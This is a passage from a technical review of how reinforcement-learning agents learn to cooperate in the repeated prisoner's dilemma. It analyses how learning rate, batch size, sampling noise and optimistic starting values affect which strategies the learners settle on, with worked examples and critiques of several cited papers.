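| 4 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 1.91 | 0.11 | Both win-stay lose-shift |

At first, player 1 gets 1.5 every other round, because player 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting. This is worth less than mutual cooperation, so player 1's target gap is 0.21 after both CC and DD. Player 2 loses 0.2 every other round, and its target gap is −0.11 in every state. So player 1 is learning to cooperate while player 2 learns to defect, and the result depends on which player changes first.

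Player 1's gap after CC starts close to zero and turns positive at the fourth update, which makes player 1 a grim-trigger player. Mutual cooperation now lasts once it begins, so player 1 has much more to gain by cooperating after DD, when player 2 also cooperates. Player 1's target gap after DD jumps from 0.21 to 2.11, and its actual gap turns positive two updates later. Player 2 still cooperates after both CC and DD at that point, so both players now use win-stay, lose-shift and have no reason to change again.

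With the same starting values, raising only the learning rate to α = 0.9 produces an endless cycle instead of lasting cooperation. At the first update, player 1's gaps after CC and DD both turn positive, while both of player 2's turn negative. The players swap strategies and keep swapping them forever, as they do at α = 1.

But a small α does not guarantee cooperation. If player 1's gaps after CC and DD had both started at −0.8, player 1 would have needed 15 updates to begin cooperating, but player 2 would have switched to always defect after 13, and both would have defected permanently.

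Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with small updates, two players who start by always defecting can also learn to cooperate. If their starting values are high enough, they first learn a strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection, then switch to win-stay, lose-shift.

### How large the basins become

To measure how often such routes lead to cooperation, Barfuss and Meylahn ran the deterministic dynamics from 250 random sets of starting values at each combination of α and ε. They used δ = 0.99 and the games with T = 1.5 and T = 1.25.

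In both games, at most 40–50% of the starts ended in win-stay, lose-shift. Reaching that level required small learning and exploration rates, and values below 0.1 for both were sufficient. Fewer than half of the starts led to always defect when both rates were below 0.1, but more than half did otherwise.

With 250 starts, a measured share of 45% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Neighbouring settings therefore can't be ranked reliably, but sampling error is far too small to explain the difference from 1.6%. The change from 1.6% to 40–50% is still not purely an effect of α, because the two calculations use different targets. In the best-response network, a learner calculates the best it could do by changing its whole strategy, whereas in the deterministic dynamics it values each action as if it will keep its present strategy afterwards. Comparisons within the scan isolate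 the effect of α better, because α varies while the rule for the targets stays the same.

The scan can show an effect of the learning rate α only where exploration is low enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. The discount factor δ was 0.99 throughout, so the scan doesn't show what happens when learners are less patient.

Players with perfect information do better by using only a tenth of it at each update, because the correct values depend on the other player's current behavior, which is about to change.

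### When slow learning favours defection

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* shows that a smaller α can also make cooperation less likely. Its learners distinguish only between mutual cooperation and all other outcomes, so they cannot represent win-stay, lose-shift. The possible equilibria are grim trigger and always defect. The learners' targets are the values of the best reply, as in the best-response network, but each update moves their estimates only a fraction α of the way to those targets.

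Where both equilibria exist, the basin of grim trigger is exactly 1/4 at α = 1 when players sometimes wait. For smaller α, the paper proves only that the basin is between 1/16 and 3/4. Its size depends on races like the one traced above. Suppose player 1 always defects and player 2 uses grim trigger. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so each player is learning to copy the other. Both end up using grim trigger if player 1 switches first, and always defecting if player 2 does.

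Let m₁ be the size of player 1's target gap after mutual cooperation, and m₂ the size of player 2's. A larger target gap pulls a player across zero sooner. If all starting gaps are equally likely and α is close to zero, the chance that the pair ends in grim trigger is

- m₁ / (2m₂) if m₁ is smaller than m₂
- 1 − m₂ / (2m₁) if m₁ is larger.

With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2 and no exploration, m₂, the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector, is 0.2 at every level of patience (δ). m₁ is the gain from cooperating forever rather than defecting once and being punished forever, so it depends heavily on δ. At δ = 0.9, m₁ is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and slow learners end in grim trigger with a probability of 99%. At δ = 0.4, m₁ is only 1.67 − 1.5 = 0.17, and the probability is 42%. With α = 1, the probability is 50% in both cases. Slow learning therefore makes cooperation much more likely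 when players are patient, but slightly less likely when δ is just above the threshold for grim trigger.

The paper tested this theory with 2,000 simulated runs at each setting, with α between 0.01 and 1. When one player started on always defect and the other on grim trigger, the formula predicted the outcomes well for α below 0.5. With random starting values, the basin of grim trigger grew from a quarter to about 60% as α approached zero, which was the largest reported increase, at close to 150%.

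A small α gives more weight to the sizes of the target gaps, so it promotes cooperation if those gaps favour cooperating. They evidently did at the high discount factor in Barfuss and Meylahn's scan, but these results do not support the broader claim that slow learning promotes cooperation in general.

### Learning from single rounds

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) varied α and δ together for ordinary Q-learners that update after every round. Their game has T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and all Q-values start near zero. After an initial period of greater exploration, they kept ε at 0.01. In each of 50 runs, they discarded the first four million rounds and averaged cooperation over a six-million-round window.

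The resulting map has three regions:

- **High cooperation**, where α is low and δ is high. Mutual cooperation is by far the commonest state, and the players usually recover from a stray defection as win-stay, lose-shift prescribes.
- **Full defection**, where learners both update quickly and care little about the future.
- **Low cooperation**, where α and δ are both low. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both occur regularly.

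In individual runs with α = 0.1, cooperation was fairly steady and rose with δ. At α = 0.5 it was much lower and fluctuated widely, and at α = 0.9 it almost disappeared, even with δ = 0.9. Instability of win-stay, lose-shift cannot explain this collapse, because in this game the strategy needs a δ of only 0.2 to be stable without exploration, and 1% exploration barely changes that threshold.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the map, but this is not independent confirmation because three of its authors also worked on the original study. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) found a similar decline in a model where reputation affects learning. At δ = 0.9, raising α moved the learners from high cooperation to full defection.

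The main studies of partial updates agree that patient learners cooperate more when α is small, but they measured this in different ways.

| Work | What one update changes | Sampling noise | δ | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barfuss and Meylahn's scan | All eight values | None | 0.99 | Share of starts that end in win-stay, lose-shift |
| *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* | All four values | None | 0.5–0.95 | Share of starts that end in grim trigger |
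| Ding and colleagues | One value | Yes | Low to high | How often the players cooperate |

The difference in noise matters most for interpreting α. When a learner updates after every round, one accidental defection by the other player can make it stop cooperating after mutual cooperation, as in the earlier worked example. In Ding and colleagues' game at δ = 0.9, one such defection is enough whenever α is above 1/3, if the learner has accurate values for win-stay, lose-shift. At α = 0.1, it would take four, with no normal round of mutual cooperation in between.

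A high learning rate can therefore destroy cooperation that online learners have established. This cannot happen in the deterministic dynamics, where a pair that has settled in an equilibrium stays there. Ding and colleagues' map reflects both this effect and the learning rate's effect on which equilibrium the learners reach first.

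## What do batch size and sampling noise do?

When a learner updates after every round, one chance event can overturn what it has learned. Learning from averages over many rounds reduces this risk, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learners with perfect averages cooperate less than those with imperfect ones. Two players who have accurately learned to always defect have no reason to change, whereas errors from small samples can move them out of mutual defection.

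### One update from K rounds

Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners repeat four steps:

1. The learner plays K rounds without changing its strategy. For each of its eight entries, it counts the visits, adds up the payoffs and records which states followed.
2. During these rounds it also revises its second table, the one it doesn't act from. After n visits, an entry in this table is the plain average of its starting value and n sampled targets.
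3. After the last round, the learner computes a target for each entry, which is the average payoff plus δ times the average value of the states that followed. It takes those state values from the second table. It then moves the entry in its acting table a fraction α of the way to the target.
4. The learner copies the acting table into the second table and resets all counts and sums to zero.

An entry that the learner never visited during a batch has no average. To avoid dividing by zero, the Barfuss and Meylahn pseudocode divides by 1, which makes the target zero. Taken literally, an unvisited entry would then lose a fraction α of its value, so at α = 0.3 a value of 6.2 would fall to about 4.4. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a batch rule that leaves unvisited entries unchanged. Barfuss, who introduced the two-table algorithm, wrote that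 it reduces to standard Q-learning at K = 1. That can be true only if unvisited entries keep their values, since a single round leaves seven of the eight entries unvisited. The shrinking may therefore be a mistake in the pseudocode, but it would greatly affect the learners' chances of escaping defection.

Batch size K ranges from 1 (online learning) to infinity (the deterministic dynamics), and *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) gives the update for both cases. An infinite batch gives exact averages for every entry only if the players explore, since otherwise some entries would never get a sample. Between these extremes, as *Learning to play public good games* (2011) points out, batch size works much like population size in evolution, in that chance matters more when either is small.

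Barfuss compared batch learners with the deterministic dynamics in several other games to see how large a batch must be for the noise to become negligible. At K = 50 rounds the learners strayed far from the predicted path, and at K = 5,000 they followed it almost perfectly. The errors in average payoffs shrank in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many rounds halved them. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, batches of 4,096 rounds are still noticeably noisy.

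### Why 4,096 rounds can be too few

The learner's own action is the same in every sample of an entry, so the only randomness comes from the other player's action. At ε = 0.1, the other player departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds. The share of departures will be close to 5% in thousands of samples of an entry, but ten samples will include no departures about 60% of the time.

The number of samples varies widely between entries. Suppose both players defect except when exploration makes them cooperate, which happens 5% of the time. Mutual cooperation then occurs with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or about 10 times in a batch of 4,096 rounds. The learner cooperates again in only 5% of the rounds that follow, so it gets a sample of cooperating after mutual cooperation about once every two batches.

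| Entry | Samples per batch, both always defect | Samples per batch, both use win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after CC | 0.5 | 3,179 |
| Defect after CC | 10 | 167 |
| Cooperate after CD | 10 | 10 |
| Defect after CD | 185 | 185 |
| Cooperate after DC | 10 | 10 |
| Defect after DC | 185 | 185 |
| Cooperate after DD | 185 | 342 |
| Defect after DD | 3,512 | 18 |

These are expected numbers for K = 4,096 and ε = 0.1. Geng and colleagues derived how they translate into noise. Let π be the probability that a given round provides a sample of an entry, and let v be the variance of the gap between a sampled target and the old value. For large batches, the variance of one update is approximately

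α²v / (Kπ).

The relevant quantity is Kπ, the expected number of samples of that entry, rather than K itself. The approximation fails when Kπ is below 1, as it is for cooperating after CC when both players always defect. Most batches then leave that entry unchanged (if unvisited entries keep their values), and the rest usually change it based on a single sample.

A single sample can end defection. In the game with T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and δ = 0.99, when both players always defect, the accurate value after mutual cooperation (CC) is 6.22 for cooperating and 6.44 for defecting. Suppose both cooperate after CC, and this is the only sample of that entry in each player's batch. Each receives 1 and computes a target of 1 + 0.99 × 6.425 = 7.36. With α = 0.3, the new value of cooperating is 6.22 + 0.3 × 1.14 = 6.56, above the 6.44 for defecting.

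Both learners have now switched from always defect to grim trigger. The switch is a mistake, because cooperating was not the better action. But both learners switched at the same time, so the switch becomes beneficial. Mutual cooperation now lasts about ten rounds whenever it occurs, and its estimated value rises. At these settings grim trigger is too harsh to be stable, so the learners then start to favour cooperation in other states too. From there they can reach win-stay, lose-shift, but they can also return to defection.

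This coincidence should happen about four times in two million rounds. With α = 0.1 it would not be enough, because the value of cooperating would rise only to 6.33. It would also not be enough if unvisited entries shrank towards zero, because about 60% of batches contain no sample of cooperating after CC. The value of cooperating there would then usually be far below 6.22, and one lucky round could not lift it above 6.44.

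Win-stay, lose-shift has no comparable weak point, because every entry gets about ten or more samples per batch, and at α = 0.3 no single sample can reverse the order of two accurate values.

### Exploration and noisy payoffs are different things

In this game, sampling noise exists only because the players explore. If neither explored, all samples of an entry within a batch would be identical. Exploration also changes the accurate values, and with them the discount factor that a cooperative strategy needs, even when the batch is infinite. Sampling noise only adds error to the learner's estimates of those values.

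*Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning* reports that Q-learners cooperated more when their payoffs fluctuated randomly, following a Lévy distribution, which occasionally produces very large shocks. This noise comes from outside the learners and would affect them even if their opponents were perfectly predictable. The result therefore doesn't show what sampling noise does, although both kinds of noise can disturb a learner's estimates.

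### More runs end in cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn tested the effect of finite batches in two games, with 1,000 random sets of starting values in each. They set ε = 0.1, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.99. The batch size was 4,096 in the game with T = 1.5 and 2,048 in the game with T = 1.25. Because T differed too, the two results can't be used to compare batch sizes.

The share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80%, compared with at most 40–50% without noise. With 1,000 runs, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

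The effect is probably larger than this comparison shows. The noise-free learners reached 40–50% only with small learning rates, and at α = 0.3 more than half of their starts led to always defect. With α held at 0.3, the gap between noisy and noise-free learning would be at least 30 percentage points.

Sampling noise may not explain all of this gap. The deterministic dynamics use the exact long-run value of the players' current strategies. A batch learner has to build up these values in its second table, which starts each batch as a copy of the old acting table. Its values therefore lag behind changes in behaviour, especially in states it rarely visits. Barfuss found that payoff and transition averages approach their exact levels much faster than the value estimates do. A finite batch thus adds both noise and delay, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Another experiment could separate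 them by giving learners exact averages for payoffs and next states while keeping the delayed values.

### Is cooperation more resistant to noise?

Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that noise dislodges pairs from every equilibrium, but less often from win-stay, lose-shift than from always defect or grim trigger, so runs would gradually accumulate at win-stay, lose-shift. Their curves fit this hypothesis. The shares of always defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, apart from occasional upward fluctuations, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept rising.

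However, these curves show only net movement. The share of runs in always defect falls by the same amount whether 10 leave and none return or 110 leave and 100 return. Noise might also have most of its effect early, by moving runs towards cooperation before they settle.

A direct test would start one group of runs with accurate values for always defect and another with accurate values for win-stay, lose-shift, then count how many runs leave their starting strategy per batch. If the hypothesis is right, more runs should leave always defect than win-stay, lose-shift. With larger batches, fewer runs should leave either strategy.

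Part of this evidence comes from Meylahn and Schäfer, who studied learners that update after every round. They started some runs with accurate values for each of the three equilibria and others with different values, and ran each for 200 million rounds. At most settings with α and ε of at least 0.1, the starting values barely affected how much time a run spent in each strategy pair, so the learners must have been leaving the equilibria they started in. But in many games they spent most of their time defecting, so noise does not by itself favour cooperation.

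According to Meylahn and Schäfer, an equilibrium's stability depends on how much the values fluctuate and how far they must move before the learner changes an action. That distance is the gap between the two actions' values in the state where they are closest. At the settings of the batch experiment, the gap in the game with T = 1.5 is 0.32 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.215 for always defect, which favours cooperation. The fluctuations also favour cooperation, because the entry that gets only half a sample per batch belongs to always defect. Both calculations support Barfuss and Meylahn's hypothesis in this game.

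Geng and colleagues went further and derived the rates at which learners leave each equilibrium, but in a simpler game. In their one-shot Stag Hunt, R is larger than T, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without repetition. Both players act from one shared table, which holds only one value for each action. When exploration is rare but each batch still contains many exploratory moves, the rates are roughly proportional to

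- exp[−K(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)] for leaving cooperation
- exp[−K(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)] for leaving defection.

Each numerator contains the squared gap that noise has to overcome, and each denominator contains the squared difference between the two payoffs that the rarely tried action can bring, which determines how noisy that action's estimate is. With payoffs of R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the exponents are −4K/α and −K/(16α), so leaving cooperation is far less likely than leaving defection.

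A larger batch makes both rates smaller but increases the ratio between them. Given unlimited time, learners with larger batches would spend a larger share of it in the more stable equilibrium, but in a simulation of fixed length they may never reach it. When Geng and colleagues started runs at defection, learners with small batches soon began to cooperate, while those with large batches kept defecting.

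They also simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs equivalent to those in the milder of Barfuss and Meylahn's two games (T = 1.25, S = −0.25). With batches of 64 rounds, learners whose starting values favoured defection moved to win-stay, lose-shift, so cooperation can also emerge with much smaller batches. These simulations don't isolate the effect of noise, because the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 during the runs and the batch size stayed the same.

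In other models, noise produces no lasting cooperation. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), for example, players learn to choose among a few fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defect, and noise from finite batches keeps them cycling between cooperation and defection. Noise can help in the long run only if a cooperative equilibrium withstands it better than defection does.

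### Other batch sizes and rates

Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the experiment with ten batch sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000, and five values each of α and ε, for a total of 250 combinations per game. They ran each combination 1,000 times and recorded the share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. The three highest values of both α and ε were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The paper lists the two lowest as 0.003 and 0.006 but reports results for ε = 0.03, so the actual values were probably 0.03 and 0.06.

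In a large proportion of the combinations, the share was close to 100%. The result of the main experiment therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. The settings still mattered in several ways:

- With ε = 0.3, there was little cooperation.
- A larger α lowered cooperation in some cases, but not consistently.
- Batch size had no consistent effect across the grid.
- With α and ε both at 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds produced high cooperation.

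A larger learning rate makes each misleading sample count for more, which can explain the mixed effect of α. It helps a pair escape from defection, as in the worked example, where one accident was enough at α = 0.3 but not at α = 0.1. It can also break up cooperation or disrupt a pair that is moving towards it.

Raising the batch size K from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the noise, but it also cuts the number of updates from 2,000 to 200. The grid covers a fairly narrow range of noise, since a tenfold increase in K reduces typical sampling errors by a factor of only about three. It doesn't show what happens between K = 1 and K = 1,000.

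The escape described earlier becomes rarer as batches grow, because a lucky sample is more likely to share its batch with unlucky ones. At ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, it should happen about nine times in two million rounds with K = 1,000, four times with K = 4,096 and once with K = 10,000. This trend would favour the smallest batches, so it can't explain why batches of 3,000 to 5,000 worked well. The reason may be that, after the escape, the pair still has to pass through several unstable strategies without noise pushing it back. Barfuss and Meylahn leave the interaction between K, α and ε as an open problem.

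### Why cooperation fails at ε = 0.3

Win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium at ε = 0.3 in both games, because the learners' discount factor is above the threshold. But this requires only that the accurate value of cooperating be higher than that of defecting, even slightly, whereas a noisy learner needs the difference to be larger than the errors in its value estimates.

The table gives the smallest gap between the two actions' accurate values when both players use the same strategy, for δ = 0.99. The last column gives the expected number of samples of cooperating after CC when both players always defect and K = 4,096.

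| ε | Win-stay, lose-shift, T = 1.5 | Always defect, T = 1.5 | Win-stay, lose-shift, T = 1.25 | Always defect, T = 1.25 | Samples of the rarest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.245 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 14 |

In the game with T = 1.5, the margin for win-stay, lose-shift falls from 0.32 to 0.03, so even small errors can reverse it. The margin for always defect grows slightly. Win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium, but noisy learners will seldom stay in it for long.

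In the game with T = 1.25, the two margins are almost equal at ε = 0.3, so they can't explain the lack of cooperation there. The reason may be the number of samples in the last column, K(ε/2)³, which grows 27-fold when the exploration rate triples. With 14 samples instead of one, a single lucky round barely changes the average. Players who always defect then estimate fairly accurately what cooperating after CC would bring, so they rarely make the error that matters most for escaping defection.

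The row for ε = 0.2 shows that the margins alone predict the outcome poorly. In the game with T = 1.5, always defect has the larger margin, yet Barfuss and Meylahn list ε = 0.2 among the settings where batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave high cooperation. With about four samples per batch, the estimate that keeps players defecting is still noisy enough to fail occasionally.

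## How much do the starting values matter?

Sampling noise can lead two learners out of mutual defection, but starting values that overrate cooperation can do so without noise. A learner with such values tries cooperating once its estimate for defection falls below its estimate for cooperation, and this earns more than mutual defection if the other player cooperates in the same round. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two players who begin by always defecting can reach win-stay, lose-shift this way. The proof assumes self-play, in which both players share one Q-table.

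### What counts as an optimistic start

The payoffs in their examples depend on a single number g between 1 and 2, with T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. These are the payoffs when two players each hold 2 units and either keep them or put them into a pool, which is multiplied by g and split equally. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses g in the same way, in a free-rider problem where a larger g makes joint cooperation more attractive.

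With g = 1.8, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. If they are rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, T is only 1.125, so a player gains little by defecting against a cooperator. Without exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is stable whenever the discount factor δ is above 0.125, and Bertrand and colleagues use δ = 0.6.

Write Q(DD, C) for the value of cooperating after mutual defection, and likewise for the other entries. The players start in DD and prefer defection in every state. The theorem also requires the following:

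- **Cooperating after DD looks better than permanent defection:** Q(DD, C) > P/(1 − δ) = 5.
- **Cooperating after CC looks better than alternating:** Q(CC, C) > R/(1 − δ) − (R − P)/(1 − δ²) = 6.5. In addition, Q(DD, C) must be below 6.5 and Q(DD, D) below Q(CC, C).
- **Cooperating after CC looks worse than permanent cooperation:** Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − δ) = 9.

The figure of 6.5 is the accurate value of defecting after CC for two players who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

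"Optimistic" starting values are higher than the accurate ones. If both players always defect, the accurate value of cooperating is 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8 in every state, whereas the theorem requires a starting value above 5 after DD and above 6.5 after CC. Both thresholds are still lower than what lasting cooperation would bring.

### From defection to cooperation in 23 rounds

The table follows one start that meets all the conditions, calculated from the update rule with α = 0.1 and no exploration.

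| Rounds played | Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, C) | Q(CC, D) | Q(CC, C) | What both players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 7.50 | Defect |
| 17 | 5.999 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 7.50 | Alternate |
| 19 | 5.999 | 6.24 | 7.77 | 7.50 | Alternate |
| 21 | 5.999 | 6.44 | 7.58 | 7.50 | Alternate |
| 23 | 5.999 | 6.61 | 7.42 | 7.50 | Cooperate |
| Long run | 5.999 | 6.76 | 7.42 | 9.00 | Cooperate |

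In the first phase, both players defect and receive 2 every round. Permanent defection is worth 5, so Q(DD, D) falls from 7 towards 5, closing 4% of the remaining distance each round. Q(DD, C) stays at 6 because neither player cooperates. After 17 rounds, Q(DD, D) is below Q(DD, C).

Both players now cooperate after DD. Each receives 3.6 and they move to CC, where the higher Q-value is 8, so Q(DD, C) rises. After CC they still prefer to defect, which earns each of them 2 and returns them to DD. The players therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each defection lowers Q(CC, D). After three cycles, Q(CC, D) is below Q(CC, C).

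From then on they also cooperate after CC. Each round of mutual cooperation raises Q(CC, C) towards 9, while Q(CC, D) stays at 7.42 because they no longer defect after CC. They still prefer to defect after CD and DC, as they did at the start, so their strategy is win-stay, lose-shift.

The time each phase takes is roughly proportional to 1/α. With α = 0.01, the first phase would last 173 rounds instead of 17.

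### Starts that fail and starts that shouldn't work but do

The next table changes one or two of the starting values in the example and keeps the others.

| Changed starting values | Condition broken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) = 4.5 | Must be above 5 | Both defect for ever |
| Q(CC, C) = 6 | Must be above 6.5 | They alternate for ever |
| Q(DD, C) = 6.8 | Must be below 6.5 | Win-stay, lose-shift after 11 rounds |
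| Q(CC, C) = 9.5, Q(CC, D) = 10 | Q(CC, C) must be below 9 | Win-stay, lose-shift, interrupted by one relapse |

In the first case, the value of defecting stops falling at 5, above 4.5, so the players never try cooperating. In the second, they try it, but Q(CC, D) settles at 6.5, above the value of 6 for cooperating.

Bertrand and colleagues write that the players do not reach win-stay, lose-shift if any assumption fails. The last two rows show that this claim is too strong. The theorem states only that the conditions are sufficient, and its proof does not use the upper limit on Q(DD, C).

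This matters in practice because Bertrand and colleagues suggest setting the starting values by letting the players first learn from entirely random play. Against a random opponent, defecting earns 2.9 a round on average and cooperating 2.7, so the accurate values are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. These values break the second condition twice, because Q(DD, C) is above 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). Yet by the same calculation as before, players who start from them reach win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds. Bertrand and colleagues also use this method for neural networks, whose starting values a designer cannot set directly.

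*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses similar starting values for learners without memory, giving each action its average payoff against all the opponent's actions, divided by 1 − δ. It interprets these values as those of players who either know the payoffs in advance or have already explored for a long time. In either case, "optimistic" starting values can be a reasonable choice by the designer. Random play produces them because a random opponent cooperates half the time.

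### What the theorem with exploration guarantees

Bertrand and colleagues then let the players explore. Their ε is half the exploration rate in the usual definition. Suppose the start meets the conditions above and ε is small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. For any tolerated probability of failure p, the theorem requires

α ≤ C × log(1/ε) / log(1/p),

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − p, the players then reach a cooperative strategy in a number of rounds of order 1/α.

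The idea of the proof is that rare exploration barely changes the path in the table:

1. Over N rounds, the probability that at most k rounds contain an exploratory move is at least 1 − 2^N × (2ε)^(k+1).
2. A single update changes a value by at most α(T − S)/(1 − δ), which is 0.5 in the example.
3. The values that the players would not update without exploration therefore move by at most 2kα(T − S)/(1 − δ). Q(DD, D) still falls towards 5, with an error of at most the same size.
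4. If k is small enough, the players' preferences in the other states stay the same, and Q(DD, D) still drops below Q(DD, C). A similar argument covers the move from alternating to win-stay, lose-shift.

A smaller learning rate α makes each phase longer, so the learners make more exploratory moves. But each of these moves also does less damage, so the number the learners can tolerate grows at the same rate.

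The guarantee is very conservative. In the example, the gap after CC is 0.5, so the smallest gap outside DD is at most 0.5, and the proof then allows no exploratory moves. Its bound would require ε below about 4 in 10 million to guarantee a 90% chance of completing just the first phase, whereas the exact probability of 17 rounds without exploration is already 90% at ε = 0.003. The theorem also describes C as independent of the discount factor, the payoffs and the starting values, although the proof derives C from k and N, which depend on all three. The theorem is best read as showing that small enough rates exist, and simulations are a better guide to their size.

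The theorem's "cooperative strategy" can be either win-stay, lose-shift or the unstable alternating strategy of the second phase. Bertrand and colleagues summarise the result as convergence to win-stay, lose-shift, but the theorem proves less than that. Exploration during the second phase can push the players back to always defecting, and they may then have to start again. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the players keep a cooperative strategy once they reach it.

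### Why does the scan show no cooperation at high exploration?

Bertrand and colleagues also measured how often the players learned to cooperate at different values of α and ε. They ran each combination 100 times for 2,000 rounds, always with an optimistic start. When both values were small, the players were very likely to learn to cooperate, as the theorem predicts. At ε = 0.2 (0.4 in the usual definition), no run ended in cooperation.

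Their explanation is that win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable at ε = 0.2. Their own appendix contradicts this. It gives the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, when the players are about to cooperate, as

δ(1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)(R − P) − ε(T − S)] − (1 − ε)(T − R) − ε(P − S).

For δ = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.88 − 0.2 = 0.117. Cooperating still has the higher value, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable. It remains stable up to ε ≈ 0.255. (The last line of the appendix's derivation ends in "+ g" where the line before it gives g − 2, but this misprint doesn't explain the discrepancy, since it makes the margin look larger.)

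A better explanation is that win-stay, lose-shift is stable, but noisy learners are too easily pushed out of it. Meylahn and Schäfer compare equilibria by the smallest gap between the two actions' values. In this game, that gap is 0.2 for always defect at every exploration rate. For win-stay, lose-shift, it falls from 0.40 at ε = 0.1 to 0.117 at ε = 0.2, and the two strategies have equal gaps at ε = 1/6.

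The size of a single update supports the same conclusion. Suppose α = 0.1 and the players have accurate values for win-stay, lose-shift. One accidental defection by the other player lowers the value of cooperating by about 0.19. This is more than the 0.117 gap between cooperating and defecting, so a single accident can end cooperation. At ε = 0.2 such accidents happen in one round out of five, so the preference for cooperating will not last long. For players who always defect, one accidental act of cooperation by the other player raises the value of cooperating by 0.14, which is less than the gap of 0.2 and so not enough to end defection.

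This would account for the failure at α = 0.1. At much smaller learning rates, one accident is too weak to reverse the preference, and the players may instead fail because they never complete the path to win-stay, lose-shift. At ε = 0.2, they explore far more often than the proof allows.

### One table or two?

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. Self-play removes the main difficulty of the prisoner's dilemma, which is that one player may cooperate while the other defects. Two players with the same table always prefer the same action in CC and in DD, so without exploration they never move from those states to CD or DC.

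The conditions on the starting values therefore don't involve the payoffs T and S. If T were 5 instead of 3.8, every number in the 23-round example would be the same, and the players would still end up with win-stay, lose-shift. But at T = 5 that strategy is stable only if δ is above 0.875, and δ is 0.6 in the example. Bertrand and colleagues exclude such games by a separate assumption, but the proof for the case without exploration doesn't depend on it. The players cooperate because they have never defected against a cooperator and so haven't learned the payoff from doing it.

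Without exploration, two players with separate tables but identical starting values would behave identically, since they would have the same experiences. The proof depends on both players changing strategy at the same moment, which they may not do if their starting values differ or one of them explores.

Suppose player 1 has the example's starting values, and player 2 has the same values except that Q(DD, C) is 5.5 instead of 6. Both sets of values meet the theorem's conditions. If the value of defecting after CD and DC is 6 for both players, then after 17 rounds player 1 cooperates but player 2 still defects.

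| After round 18 | Shared table | Player 1, separate table | Player 2, separate table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in that round | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Q(DD, C) | 6.00 → 6.24 | 6.00 → 5.94 | 5.50 |
| Q(DD, D) | 5.999 | 5.999 | 5.999 → 6.14 |

The first attempt at cooperation encourages another when the players share a table, but with separate tables it makes player 1 go back to preferring defection and makes player 2 value defection more. Player 1 will try again a few rounds later, because its value of defecting continues to fall. The two players may eventually cooperate in the same round, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will. Extending the theorem would require tracking two tables as their values diverge and working out how much time the pair spends in each combination of strategies. Bertrand and colleagues leave this for future work.

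They cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that learners with separate tables still cooperate most of the time. But those learners were much more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 in the online runs, so the simulations don't show that the optimistic route works for independent learners at δ = 0.6.

Even a small difference between two learners' starting values can change the long-run outcome. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies independent learners without memory, whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. In its model, which averages out the noise, two learners with δ = 0.8 and identical starting values eventually settle at a cooperation probability of about 23% each, but if those values differ even slightly, their behaviour oscillates forever.

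Goll and colleagues also varied the overall level of the starting values while keeping the initial probabilities of cooperating the same. Some pairs with low starting values cooperated for a very long time before the oscillations set in, but no pair with the highest possible values did, which suggests that optimism does not always help. A likely reason is that inflated values make learners abandon whatever they are doing, because the action they use most loses value first. This helps players who begin by defecting, but it can also end cooperation.

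### How long does the start keep its influence?

Schaefer tested both kinds of start on independent learners with one round of memory. In the main simulations, every entry began at R/(1 − δ), the value of permanent cooperation. In a second set, every entry began at zero, the value of permanent defection in that game. With the payoffs used above, the corresponding starts would be 9 and 5. The pessimistic start therefore equals the value that Q(DD, C) has to exceed in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem.

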